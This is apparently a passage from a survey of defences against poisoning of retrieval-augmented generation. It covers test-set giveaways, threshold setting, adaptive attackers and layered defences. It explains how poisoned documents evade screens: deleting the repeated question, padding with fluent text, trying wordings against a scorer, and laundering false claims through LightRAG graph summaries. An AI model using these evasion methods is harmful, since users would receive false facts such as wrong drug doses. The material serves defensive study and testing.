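In the mixed run, the agent wrongly flagged none of the 85 clean samples and was 91 percent accurate overall, compared with 85 percent for trusting everything. The rates are uncertain because there were so few poisoned samples, and the true detection rate for the mixture could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 64 percent. Some of the misses also happened because the retriever never returned the poisoned document. Still, the agent missed every swapped number, and changing 40 mg to 80 mg in an otherwise genuine guideline is that type of poison.

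Across three language models, the trust score had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's writing style mattered more than its size. Opening a correct answer with "Based on the provided context" lowered its NLI support and therefore its trust score, so a threshold that suits one model can be wrong for another.

The agent also did worse on FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. On a set of 40 secure-coding rules, it again caught injected instructions reliably but had trouble with contradictions and subtle weakening. Giri and colleagues recommend using clean examples to set a new threshold for each model and subject. They set it at the 10th percentile of the clean trust scores, so about one clean sample in ten will fall below it. A new threshold doesn't help much with swapped names and numbers, because their scores hardly differ from those of clean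 samples. Giri and colleagues say the system has to check those claims against outside knowledge.

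## Testing a screen and setting its threshold

Researchers who test a screen usually write the poisoned documents themselves, and they often introduce features unrelated to whether a document is false. A screen can then score well by detecting those features. A sound test has five steps.

1. Profile the poison set to find such giveaways.
2. Remove the giveaways one at a time, and test the screen again each time.
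3. Confirm that the retriever still returns the edited documents.
4. Measure the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the deployed threshold.
5. Try an attacker who knows how the screen works.

Most of this procedure comes from *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, in which Kumar and Sahaym tested ten defences on four collections: Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Seven were published filters that they re-implemented, and the other three were their own learned scorer at three thresholds. The scorer is a small neural network whose inputs include a document's length and whether it repeats the question.

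The study is small, and the paper is an unreviewed preprint. Each collection had 21,000 to 34,000 documents and 100 target questions, with 40 questions for training, 20 for setting thresholds and 40 for the final test. Keeping these groups separate matters. In an earlier version of the paper, one comparison filter scored perfectly because the authors had fitted it to the test documents and their labels. They have withdrawn all of that version's results.

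### Profile the poison set

Kumar and Sahaym describe a poison set with two numbers, which anyone can compute without running a defence.

- Containment is the share of poisoned documents that repeat the target question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing.
- Length overlap is the share of poisoned documents whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents.

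If containment is 1, a program that only searches each passage for the question will find all the poisoned passages. If length overlap is 0, counting words may be enough to find them. The table gives both numbers for PoisonedRAG passages. The last column is the 95th percentile of clean passage lengths divided by the 5th.

| Collection | Containment | Length overlap | Spread of clean lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
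| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 24.4 |
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.6 |
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.91 | 5.6 |
| Legal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, question deleted | 0.00 | 1.00 | 24.4 |

Containment is 1 throughout because PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question in front of every passage it plants. The passages in the published archive don't include the question, so two teams that both report testing on PoisonedRAG may have used different texts. The legal overlap is 0 because Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into chunks of exactly 150 words, which makes any other length stand out.

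To test how well the giveaways alone identify poison, they built one detector that only counted words and another that only looked for the question. On the medical poison, each detector caught every poisoned document and removed at most 0.5 percent of clean ones. Four of the eight distinct screens also caught all of the medical poison, but that is no evidence that they can do more than these two detectors.

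Looking for the repeated question is a rule worth keeping because it reduces accuracy only slightly when nobody has attacked the system. *CamoDocs* (2026) found almost no loss on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and a loss of about 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points on MS MARCO. But an attacker can defeat the rule by deleting the question.

Kumar and Sahaym also checked the poison in 21 published evaluations of defences.

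| Poison used in the evaluation | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Verifiably contains the target question | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
| Built without the question, from optimised tokens or a rewritten genuine passage | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from what the authors published | 6 |

In the test of D-SCAN, an attention detector, the poisoned passages had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones exactly 100, so word count alone would separate them with an AUROC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 evaluations reported no false-positive rate at the deployed threshold. Three included a test without the repeated question, but reported only attack success for that test.

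Even if the poisoned documents in a test contain a giveaway, the defence may not have used it. The RobustRAG paper, for example, repeated its planted text five to ten times, but its defence doesn't try to detect poisoned documents, so it had no use for the repetition.

### Remove the giveaways one at a time

In the cleanest experiment, Kumar and Sahaym took PoisonedRAG's own Natural Questions passages and deleted the question from the start of each, changing nothing else.

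| Screen | Miss rate with question | Miss rate without | False-positive rate without | AUROC with question | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.773 | 0.729 |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.1% | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 15.3% | – | – |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% | – | – |
| NLI filter based on ReliabilityRAG | 93.5% | 86.6% | 38.8% | – | – |
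| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.4% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Search for the question only | 0% | 88.2% | 2.3% | 1.000 | 0.718 |

RAGuard, previously the best of the published filters that judge each document by its text, now missed three-quarters of the poison. The NLI filter did badly even with the question included, probably because the five planted passages agreed with one another and formed the largest consistent group. Kumar and Sahaym's scorer still performed well, but mainly because the planted passages were short. When they made the poison imitate real passages in style and length, the scorer's AUROC fell to 0.518, barely better than guessing.

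TrustRAG and RAGDefender depended much less on the question because they look for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG's five passages resemble one another even without the question. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed this using the released code for both filters. In one setting, each filter received five clean and five poisoned passages. In the other, it received only the retriever's top five of those ten.

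| Filter and passages | Poison removed, with question | Poison removed, without | Clean passages removed, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, all ten | 99.6% | 98.0% | 12.2% |
| TrustRAG, top five | 99.0% | 85.0% | 7.7% |
| RAGDefender, all ten | 88.4% | 83.0% | 7.0% |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4% | 59.6% | 24.6% |

This is good evidence that deleting the question doesn't defeat every filter. But the removal rates don't show that, with the question included, the top five passages were all poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no passages for 84. Planting five similar passages also makes the attack easier to detect, a problem an attacker avoids by planting only one.

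The feature that gives poisoned text away varies between collections. Deleting the question from that text raised the learned scorer's miss rate by 0.9 percentage points on medical documents and 42.1 on financial ones, while padding the text to a normal length raised it by 98.3 and 1.4 points, respectively. A tester who tried only one of these edits could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Padding changes a document's content as well as its length, so a padding test needs a control. Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical poison first with ordinary sentences from clean documents, then with the same words in random order. The ordinary sentences raised the miss rate to 36.1 percent for the perplexity filter and 51.9 percent for RAGuard. With the shuffled words, both caught every poisoned document. The misses were therefore caused by the fluent sentences, which made the whole document look normal,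 and not by the added length.

The two profile numbers can serve as a warning about a test set, but they can't predict how a particular screen will do on it. The direction of the effect predicted from the profile was wrong in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. Kumar and Sahaym also generated the poison from templates in 15 of 16 combinations of collection and attack, and used only one retriever in the main tests.

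### Check that the retriever still returns the edited poison

An edit that gets a document past the screen may also keep the retriever from returning it. The attack works only if the edited document reaches the candidate list, passes the screen and still contains the false claim.

Deleting the question from the Natural Questions passages passes this check, because the retriever still returned 93 percent of them, compared with 99 percent before. In a collection of millions of documents, it would probably return fewer. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both giveaways from the medical poison, the retriever returned only 18 percent. The learned scorer missed every document that remained, but this 100 percent miss rate greatly overstates the danger because the other 82 percent never reached the screen. Poison that imitated real medical abstracts was more successful. The retriever returned 95.8 percent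 of it, and the scorer again missed all of what it was given.

The result also depends on how many documents the system retrieves. In *TRIS* (2026), which tests a three-layer defence, rewording the repeated question still left an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages in the top 50 on Natural Questions. That matters less if the system passes only five documents to the model. In the top-five test of TrustRAG and RAGDefender, deleting the question cut the average number of planted passages from 4.79 to 2.40.

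### Source labels that give away the answer

Tests of provenance defences can have the same fault. If every poisoned document is labelled untrusted and every clean one trusted, a defence can get a perfect score using the label alone.

Kumar and Sahaym had to invent sources for their documents, and these identified the poison perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding source trust to their scorer therefore leaked the answer, and they don't count the resulting rise in AUROC on the padded medical poison, from 0.953 to 0.998, as a detection result. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a memory system that limits the influence of low-trust sources resisted every flood of planted text. An oracle had assigned the trust levels, so this result shows how the system performs with correct labels but doesn't test whether it can obtain them.

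A tester can calculate how much the label gives away. Suppose that a share u of clean documents has an untrusted label and a share v of poisoned documents has a trusted one. Take one poisoned and one clean document at random. The label ranks them correctly if the poisoned one is untrusted and the clean one trusted, and a pair with the same label counts as half. So the label alone has

AUROC = (1 − v)(1 − u) + ½[(1 − v)u + v(1 − u)] = 1 − (u + v)/2

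When u and v are both zero, this is 1. If 30 percent of clean documents are untrusted and 10 percent of poisoned ones are trusted, it is 0.80. A screen that uses provenance has to beat this number to show that it improves on the label alone.

Mixed-source collections correct the fault by including honest documents from untrusted channels, as Karunanidhi's two additional memory collections did. The four test runs on them cost $11.22 in model use and showed that a seemingly effective ranking rule could shut out true answers. Neither collection included poisoned documents with a trusted label, which a tester would need to study hijacked accounts or laundering.

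### Measure at the deployed threshold

Kumar and Sahaym's learned scorer removes documents that score 0.5 or more. When they padded the medical poison and tested the scorer on it, the AUROC was good but the 0.5 threshold was useless.

| Medical poison | AUROC | Miss rate at the deployed threshold | Miss rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Padded with ordinary sentences | 0.880 | 98.5% | 57.0% |
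| Padded with shuffled words | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Padded with invented words | 0.999 | 97.4% | 0% |

The scorer had learned to score short documents as poisoned. Padding pushed the scores of poisoned documents below 0.5, but most of them still scored higher than most clean documents. The ranking therefore stayed mostly correct, but the screen let nearly everything through. With the shuffled words, the share of planted documents that reached the model rose from 0 to 94 percent.

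The last column gives the miss rate at a matched false-positive rate. The tester adjusts the threshold until the screen removes 5 percent of clean documents, then measures the share of poisoned documents it misses. This makes screens comparable, since any screen can miss less by removing more. For example, TrustRAG's first stage missed only 0.9 percent of the financial poison but removed 66.5 percent of the clean documents. The matched figure also shows whether a better threshold could help, while the deployed figure measures the system as it runs.

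Setting a new threshold from the scores of clean documents helped somewhat with poisoned medical text padded with ordinary sentences. The miss rate fell from 98.3 to 75.0 percent, and the false-positive rate rose by about 1.5 points. When both giveaways were removed, AUROC was 0.503, which is about chance, so no threshold could reliably separate poisoned text from clean text.

The fault was specific to this scorer. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without document length, its miss rate on the shuffled-word poison fell from 98.8 to 2.6 percent. A model built from decision trees with the same inputs missed none of it, but that model also failed once both giveaways were gone.

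Setting a threshold from clean documents doesn't guarantee the intended false-positive rate either. DRS, a detector that looks for unusual embeddings, was set to remove 1 percent of clean documents but removed 10.3 percent. In an earlier draft, it removed most of them, because Kumar and Sahaym had fitted it to 199 documents, too few to estimate what was normal for embeddings of 384 numbers each. Sample size also limits simpler filters, because with 200 clean documents, a threshold at the 99th percentile depends on the two or three highest scores.

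Even a threshold with the right false-positive rate can fail when the attack changes. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested two detectors that use the pattern of retrieval scores, each set to flag 1 percent of clean questions. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the answer contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages per question, neither detector caught any of the 96 such cases. One planted passage probably stands out from the clean ones, while five can fill the list with similarly high scores.

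### What the error rates mean when poison is rare

Suppose 10 of 1,000 retrieved documents are poisoned, and a screen has a miss rate of 20 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The screen removes 8 of the 10 poisoned documents and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one in seven of the documents it removes is poisoned.

| Poisoned documents per 1,000 | Poisoned documents removed | Clean documents removed | Share of removed documents that are poisoned |
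|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

The screen and its error rates are the same in every row. Test sets usually resemble the lower rows. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, for example, between 9 and 75 percent of the retrieved documents were poisoned. An operator whose collection is mostly clean should expect the screen to remove far more good documents than bad ones.

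A filter can remove many passages even when there is no attack. CoordGuard, the filter in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026), removed passages for 92 percent of poisoned questions and 90 percent of clean ones, taking out an average of about 2.4 of the five passages. It removed all five for under 0.2 percent of questions, and reporting only that figure would make the filter seem harmless on clean questions.

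### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a document is poisoned, M the cost of letting a poisoned document through and R the cost of removing a clean one. Letting the document through costs p × M on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × R. Removal is the better choice when

p × M ≥ (1 − p) × R

Solving for p gives

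p ≥ R / (R + M) = 1 / (1 + ρ), where ρ = M/R

The ratio ρ is the number of wrongly removed documents that are as bad as one missed poisoned document. The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.09 if a miss is 10 times as bad, and 0.05 if a miss is 20 times as bad. A medical assistant would therefore remove documents on much weaker suspicion than a film guide.

The formula is standard, and Kumar and Sahaym tested it on their scorer. On the padded legal poison, it cut the total cost per 1,000 questions from 4,195 to 2,585. The miss rate fell from 6.3 to 3.6 percent, while the false-positive rate rose from 4.1 to 8.1 percent. But the formula can fail in several ways.

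- The score may not be a true probability. Kumar and Sahaym's scorer learned from data in which 34.3 percent of documents were poisoned. If it gives a document a score of 0.5 in a collection where 1 percent are poisoned, the real probability is only about 2 percent, even if the scorer was perfectly calibrated on its training data. With a cost ratio of 10, the rule would remove a document that it should keep.
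- The scores may all be close to 0 or 1, so that moving the threshold changes nothing. In 12 of 26 tests, three different threshold rules made identical decisions about every document. In two of the 12, the cost ratio was 1, which makes the first two rules the same by definition. (The paper's text says five, but its detailed results show two.)
- The formula treats each document separately, so it doesn't cover a group of documents that are harmful only together. It also assumes that every miss costs the same, although a false drug dose is worse than a false publication date.

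The first problem has a standard correction, which converts the score into odds and rescales them:

corrected odds = score odds × [b / (1 − b)] / [b₀ / (1 − b₀)]

Here b₀ is the share of poisoned documents in the training data and b is the share in the running system. The correction works only if the scores were accurate on the training data and the poisoned documents in the running system resemble those in the training data. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the correction made no difference on medical and financial documents, and on legal documents it raised the cost per 1,000 questions from 200 to 325.

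An operator can avoid relying on probabilities by testing several thresholds on documents that played no part in building the screen. For each threshold, with miss rate m and false-positive rate f, the average cost per document is

b × m × ρ + (1 − b) × f

measured in wrongly removed clean documents. The table applies this to 1,000 documents, 10 of them poisoned. The first threshold is the one from the base-rate example, and the second is an invented alternative that removes fewer documents.

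| Threshold | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Cost if ρ = 5 | Cost if ρ = 10 | Cost if ρ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100% | 0% | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Strict | 20% | 5% | 60 | 70 | 150 |
| Lenient | 40% | 1% | 30 | 50 | 210 |

If a miss is five times as bad as a wrong removal, the strict threshold is worse than no screen, but at 50 times it is the best of the three. The calculation still requires an estimate of how common poisoned documents are and a test set that resembles what attackers will plant.

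### Try an attacker who knows the screen

Kumar and Sahaym let their attacker check up to 500 times per document whether their own scorer would accept a wording. They then ran the other screens on the finished documents without adapting the documents further.

| Screen | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | 3.0% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
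| RAGuard | 16.2% | 89.7% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 36.8% | 4.0% | 23.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 6.9% | 19.8% | 48.7% |

The retriever still returned 87 percent of the adapted documents. TrustRAG caught most of them but removed nearly half of the clean documents. An attacker who adapted to the other screens directly would probably do better against them.

It is unclear how much of the increase came from the adaptation. The paper describes the original passages as lacking the repeated question, but the "before" figures look more like the earlier results for passages that included it. If the original passages did include the question, deleting it could account for most of RAGuard's decline.

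Kumar and Sahaym also tested an attacker who first built up a good record for a source. All the adapted documents then passed their scorer. In a simulation, reviewers had to confirm that 19 documents from such a source were poisoned before its trust fell back to neutral.

An adaptive test should also confirm that the attack evades the check it targets. Otherwise, a low success rate may just mean that the attack was badly made. Mohanty and colleagues did this for TriShieldRAG, a three-layer defence. Against the original PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG cut attack success from 79 to 1 percent. They then left out the repeated question, gave each document a plausible title, and confirmed that all 500 test documents passed the first layer. This modified attack succeeded 62 percent of the time against TriShieldRAG, compared with 56 percent with no defence.

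Testers should state how much their attacker knew. *TRIS* defines four levels of adaptation but tests only an attacker who knows the system's general design. It leaves attackers who know the system's judging model or all its internals to future work. Most of the studies Liu and colleagues surveyed used attacks that didn't adapt.

### Check the answers as well

Removing poisoned documents is useful only if the answers improve. Dahal and Xiong propose answering each question with and without poison, each time with and without the defence, and saving all four answers. A tester can then count the attacks that the defence prevented and any that it introduced.

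One study tested adapted versions of several defences on 100 questions from each dataset. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG removed the attacker's claim from 20 answers but added it to 20 others, so the number of answers containing the claim stayed at 60. Reading these 40 cases by hand showed that the defence had actually prevented 16 successful attacks and introduced 6. In the other 14 cases where it seemed to introduce one, the answer mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it.

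TrustRAG lowered the number of answers endorsing the false claim from 35 to 11, as judged by a language model. These counts are approximate because the judge was uncertain about roughly ten answers in each group. A simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number from 35 to 61.

TrustRAG's effect on ordinary questions remained unclear. On 200 HotpotQA questions with no poisoned documents, the judge couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect, compared with 80 without a defence. Some of the fall in attack success may therefore come from vaguer answers.

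### A reporting checklist

This list combines Kumar and Sahaym's reporting rules with the other checks that a reader needs.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Poison set | Who wrote it, documents planted per question, containment, length overlap and the spread of clean lengths |
| Source labels | Share of clean documents with untrusted labels, share of poisoned ones with trusted labels, and the AUROC of the label alone |
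| Edits | Results after removing at least two giveaways separately, including edits that made no difference |
| Retrieval | Share of edited documents that the retriever still returns and that still make the false claim |
| Threshold | How the operator set it, on how many clean documents, and the intended and actual false-positive rates |
| Detection | Miss rate and false-positive rate at the deployed threshold, miss rate at a matched false-positive rate, AUROC, and the number of distinct scores |
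| Costs | Expected share of poisoned documents and the assumed cost ratio |
| Adaptive attacker | What the attacker knew, the number of attempts, and whether the documents evaded the targeted check |
| Answers under attack | Attack success, correct answers, refusals, and attacks prevented and introduced |
| Answers without an attack | Accuracy and refusal rate with and without the screen, and how often the screen removed every document |
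| Scale | Number of questions and documents, the range of uncertainty, and whether the code is original or re-implemented |

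## Choosing and combining rules and learned models

Besides error rates, an operator choosing a screen has to consider how to answer publishers whose pages are screened out, how to update the screen as documents change and how much the computing will cost. On these three points, the information a screen uses often matters more than whether it is a rule or a learned model. A provenance rule uses records that the receiving system made itself, while text rules and most learned screens use words that an attacker may have written.

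| Question for the operator | Provenance rule | Text rule | Learned screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff explain a removal? | Yes: "not on the approved list" | Usually: "repeats the question word for word" | Only in general terms |
| What upkeep does it need? | Registering every new document and revision | New patterns as attacks and documents change | New examples, retraining and a new threshold |
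| What happens to an honest new source? | It stays out until someone registers it | Same treatment as any other | Same treatment, but an unfamiliar style may raise its score |
| How does drift show? | Revised documents stop matching their hashes | Error rates change without warning | Error rates change without warning |
| What must an attacker who knows it do? | Get into a trusted channel | Avoid the pattern | Try wordings until one passes |

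### Explanations and appeals

Suppose a screen removes a pharmacists' association's page. If the reason was that the page was missing from the manifest, staff can tell the association, which can ask them to register it. If the reason was that the page repeated a common question word for word, the association can reply that it publishes answers to frequently asked questions. A clustering filter is also a written rule, but it is harder to appeal against because it removes a page for resembling others retrieved for the same question, and the association has no control over those pages.

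A learned screen gives only a score. Kumar and Sahaym found out what their scorer depended on by retraining it with one group of inputs removed at a time. The results are useful to the developer, but they don't explain why the association's page scored 0.93.

An appeal also takes a reviewer's time, which the operator can include when setting thresholds. Kumar and Sahaym describe a rule with three possible actions: let the document through, remove it or send it to a person. As before, let p be the probability that the document is poisoned, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of a wrong removal. Let A be the cost of a review, and assume that the reviewer always decides correctly. The average costs are p × M for letting the document through, (1 − p) × R for removing it and A for reviewing it. Review is therefore the cheapest action when

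A/M < p < 1 − A/R

If the loss is 1 for a wrong removal, 10 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, a person should review every document with p between 0.05 and 0.50. Review is never worthwhile if its loss exceeds MR/(M + R), which is 0.91 here. Like the earlier threshold formula, this calculation needs scores that are true probabilities. The main experiments didn't use the review option. Review takes hours and users expect answers in seconds, so it works better when documents enter the collection than when someone asks a question.

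### Upkeep and drift

Rules can take a lot of work to maintain. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. One of its defences compared figures with a 145-row table of official values. The table covered only about half of the 150 test questions, because many answers were lists or explanations that didn't fit the format. Someone would also have to update it for each new edition of the regulations.

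Learned screens can change without the operator changing anything. During He's project, DeepSeek began serving a newer model under an old model's name. All the tests took place after the switch, so it didn't distort the comparisons. But an operator who had set a threshold using the old model would have needed to remeasure the error rates, and might not have known that the model had changed.

### Running cost

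Learned screens can be much faster than rules. Kumar and Sahaym timed their ten defences on a desktop computer without a graphics card, with ten candidate documents per question. The last column shows the average share of clean documents each screen removed across four collections attacked with PoisonedRAG.

| Screen | What it does | Time per question | Clean documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
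| DRS | Looks for unusual embeddings | 0.4 ms | 10.3% |
| Duplicate filter | Compares hashes and embeddings | 0.4 ms | 3.9% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | Runs a small neural network | 6 ms | 2.1% |
| RAGDefender | Groups similar passages | 19 ms | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups similar passages | 125 ms | 24.4% |
| RAGuard | Combines perplexity and similarity | 487 ms | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | Runs GPT-2 on each document | 503 ms | 0.3% |
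| NLI check | Looks for contradictions between documents | 7,258 ms | 42.0% |

The perplexity screen follows a written rule, but it has to run a language model to compute the perplexity. The learned scorer works from inputs such as document length, word overlap and embeddings, so it took about an eightieth of the perplexity screen's time. Adding cost-based thresholds and source trust raised its time to 12 ms. The NLI check is slow because it compares documents in pairs, and ten documents make 45 pairs. If each computer handled one question at a time, the NLI check would occupy 84 of these computers to process a million questions a day, while the learned scorer would occupy one for under two hours.

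The slowest check also removed the most clean documents, so slower checking didn't produce better results here. The scorer's low error rates depended on telltale signs in the poisoned test documents, so they aren't a reason to adopt it.

### The case for each

Rules work best when the operator knows every legitimate publisher. A provenance rule can then ignore a document's wording, so an attacker gains nothing by writing better. The attacker has to steal a password, bribe an insider or trick a member of staff into approving a document. Staff can state such a rule in a sentence, check any decision by hand and run the rule with almost no computation.

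Learned models are strongest when no list of publishers exists, or when attackers can phrase the same thing in too many ways to list. The Aegis memory system, for example, missed most direct injections until a language model was added to its written rules. A conflict model can detect that a page on a hijacked ministry site contradicts other official pages, whereas a rule that checks only the address would let it through. The model can also evaluate a correct report from an unknown author, which a strict provenance rule would exclude.

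Rules and learned models have different weaknesses, so combining them is an obvious idea. Suppose three screens each miss 20 percent of poisoned documents. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8 percent of poisoned documents (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three, but if they all miss the same documents, 20 percent do. Two studies measured what happens in practice.

### TriShieldRAG and its shared evidence

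Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG from three layers.

1. An entry rule gives each document a suspicion score and blocks it at 0.5 or above. Repeating the target question word for word adds 0.5, a question-like sentence in a short document adds 0.4, and stock phrases such as "verified records" add 0.3. Very repetitive wording can also raise the score. A check for unusual embeddings was part of the design but inactive in the tests.
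2. A ranker gives each remaining document a trust score and drops it below 0.35.
3. Three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the same documents, and the system accepts an answer that two of them share. If all three disagree, it discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and holds one more vote. A question can therefore need six model calls.

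TriShieldRAG stopped nearly all of the original PoisonedRAG attacks on Natural Questions, but not the adapted attack that left out the repeated question. The table also includes HotpotQA and shows attack success rates in percent, with five planted passages per question.

| Attack | Natural Questions, no defence | Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG | HotpotQA, no defence | HotpotQA, TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
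| Original | 79 | 1 | 89 | 10 |
| Adapted | 56 | 62 | 86 | 85 |

The entry rule produced nearly all of the success against the original attack. Every passage in that attack scored 0.5, entirely because it repeated the question. Planted passages without the question scored only 0.10 to 0.31. On Natural Questions, the rule blocked the poison for 99 of 100 questions, so almost none reached the later layers.

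The ranker then had to separate true from false documents using this formula:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The source value is 1 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for a document tagged as poisoned. Consistency measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents, and relevance comes from the retriever.

In the experiments, the planted documents carried the tag "POISONED" and the clean ones counted as unknown. This gave every clean document an advantage of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. No real system could provide this advantage, because it would have to know in advance which documents were poisoned. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge this and correct an earlier version of the paper, which said the tag made no difference.

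Even the tag may not be enough. In the dose example, the attacker could plant several similar blog pages, so that each has a consistency of 0.8 while the guideline has 0.3. These consistency values are invented, and the relevance values are the earlier similarity scores.

| Document | Source value | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted blog page, tagged as poisoned | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| Planted blog page, unknown source | 0.5 | 0.685 |
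| Guideline, unknown source | 0.5 | 0.450 |
| Guideline, approved source | 1.0 | 0.675 |

The tagged blog page outranks the guideline if the system doesn't recognise the ministry. Without the tag, the blog page outranks the guideline even when the ministry is an approved source.

Mohanty and colleagues found that consistency can favour planted passages even when most of the retrieved documents are clean, which they had not expected. The planted passages resembled one another so closely that they became the more consistent group once they made up 21 percent of the retrieved documents on Natural Questions and 25 percent on HotpotQA. The figure was 56 percent on MS MARCO, where ordinary web pages also resemble one another. The researchers' formula for predicting this point failed, so an operator would have to measure it for each collection.

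The vote depends on the same documents. To study this, the researchers planted zero to five passages directly among the five documents for each question from Natural Questions.

| Planted passages out of five | Attack success | Average agreement between models | Questions where the second retrieval discarded a clean document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
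| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when all the evidence was false. They came from different companies, but they had read the same five passages, so their mistakes weren't independent. On several questions Claude gave the right answer or pointed out a contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. RobustRAG avoids this dependence by having the model answer from each document separately.

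It is less clear why TriShieldRAG did worse than no defence on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues blame the second retrieval, which they say discards clean documents once the ranker rates poisoned ones as more trustworthy. Their table gives this explanation little support, because clean documents were discarded mainly when there were no poisoned documents and never when there were three or more. Another possible cause is that TriShieldRAG used a panel of models, while the undefended system used only one. The difference didn't appear on HotpotQA, so the safer conclusion is that the three layers gave no protection against the adapted attack.

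### Eight combinations on building regulations

He tested every combination of three layers, which shows whether each still helps when the others are present. The system used LightRAG, an open-source program that retrieves text chunks and builds a knowledge graph. To build the graph, a language model reads each document, picks out entities (such as "escape stair") and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. The prompt contains both the chunks and the descriptions.

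The collection held two large official volumes of guidance on UK building regulations. The 150 questions covered matters such as the minimum width of a stair. He planted five passages for each of 72 questions and none for the other 78. He designed the passages to attack the graph by making conflicting claims about where a rule applies. He ran every combination three times.

- The manifest filter gives a chunk a large bonus if its file is on the approved list with a matching hash, and a penalty if it can't be traced to the list. Chunks from unlisted files then rank too low to enter the prompt.
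- The graph check removes relations whose numbers contradict the table of official values.
- The answer check uses an NLI model to compare each sentence of the answer with the sources it cites. If the sources don't support a sentence, the system withholds the answer and tells the user to consult the original text.

An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value and left out the correct one. A refusal counted as an incorrect answer. All figures in the table are percentages. The last figure is an estimate from the thesis's pooled results.

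| Layers in use | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Manifest filter | 2.3 | 0 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| Graph check | 16.7 | 0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Answer check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Manifest filter and graph check | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Manifest filter and answer check | 0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
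| Graph check and answer check | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| All three | 0 | 79.6 | 16.7 | about 26 |

Attack success alone is a poor basis for choosing, because the two combinations that reduce it to zero also refuse more than three-quarters of the poisoned questions. The manifest filter alone lets 2.3 percent of attacks succeed but answers 85.7 percent of poisoned questions correctly, twice the undefended system's share. Adding the answer check reduces correct answers to 19.4 percent of poisoned questions, because the system withholds many answers that were right.

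The answer check failed because LightRAG cites whole files rather than passages. The NLI model therefore compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks and could seldom confirm it. In the main test, it never found a contradiction. This is a good reason not to use an NLI model this way, but it doesn't show how well one would work with precise citations.

The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered only half the questions, and the planted passages mostly disputed where a rule applied instead of giving a number that could be checked against the table.

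In a separate test without poison, the manifest filter left accuracy unchanged, and based on the statistical analysis, a loss of more than 4.6 points is unlikely. This is partly because every document in that test was on the approved list, so every chunk got the same bonus and the bonus couldn't change their order. The filter also penalises chunks that only one of the system's search methods ranks highly. When He based this penalty on a different search of the graph, accuracy fell by 32 points, so a small change can ruin an otherwise good rule.

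### How text got past the manifest filter

The manifest filter kept every planted chunk out of the prompt, but a few attacks still succeeded. For two questions where the attack succeeded, the full prompt was captured three times each. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared in the graph's descriptions and not in any chunk.

LightRAG read the planted files when it built the graph, before the filter acted, and merged their claims into descriptions that don't record their source documents. The operator's own software had thus laundered the claims through a summary. When a question arrived, the filter removed the planted chunks but couldn't recognise the same claims in the descriptions.

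He also added a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance by the same route and wrote 20 questions that depended on it.
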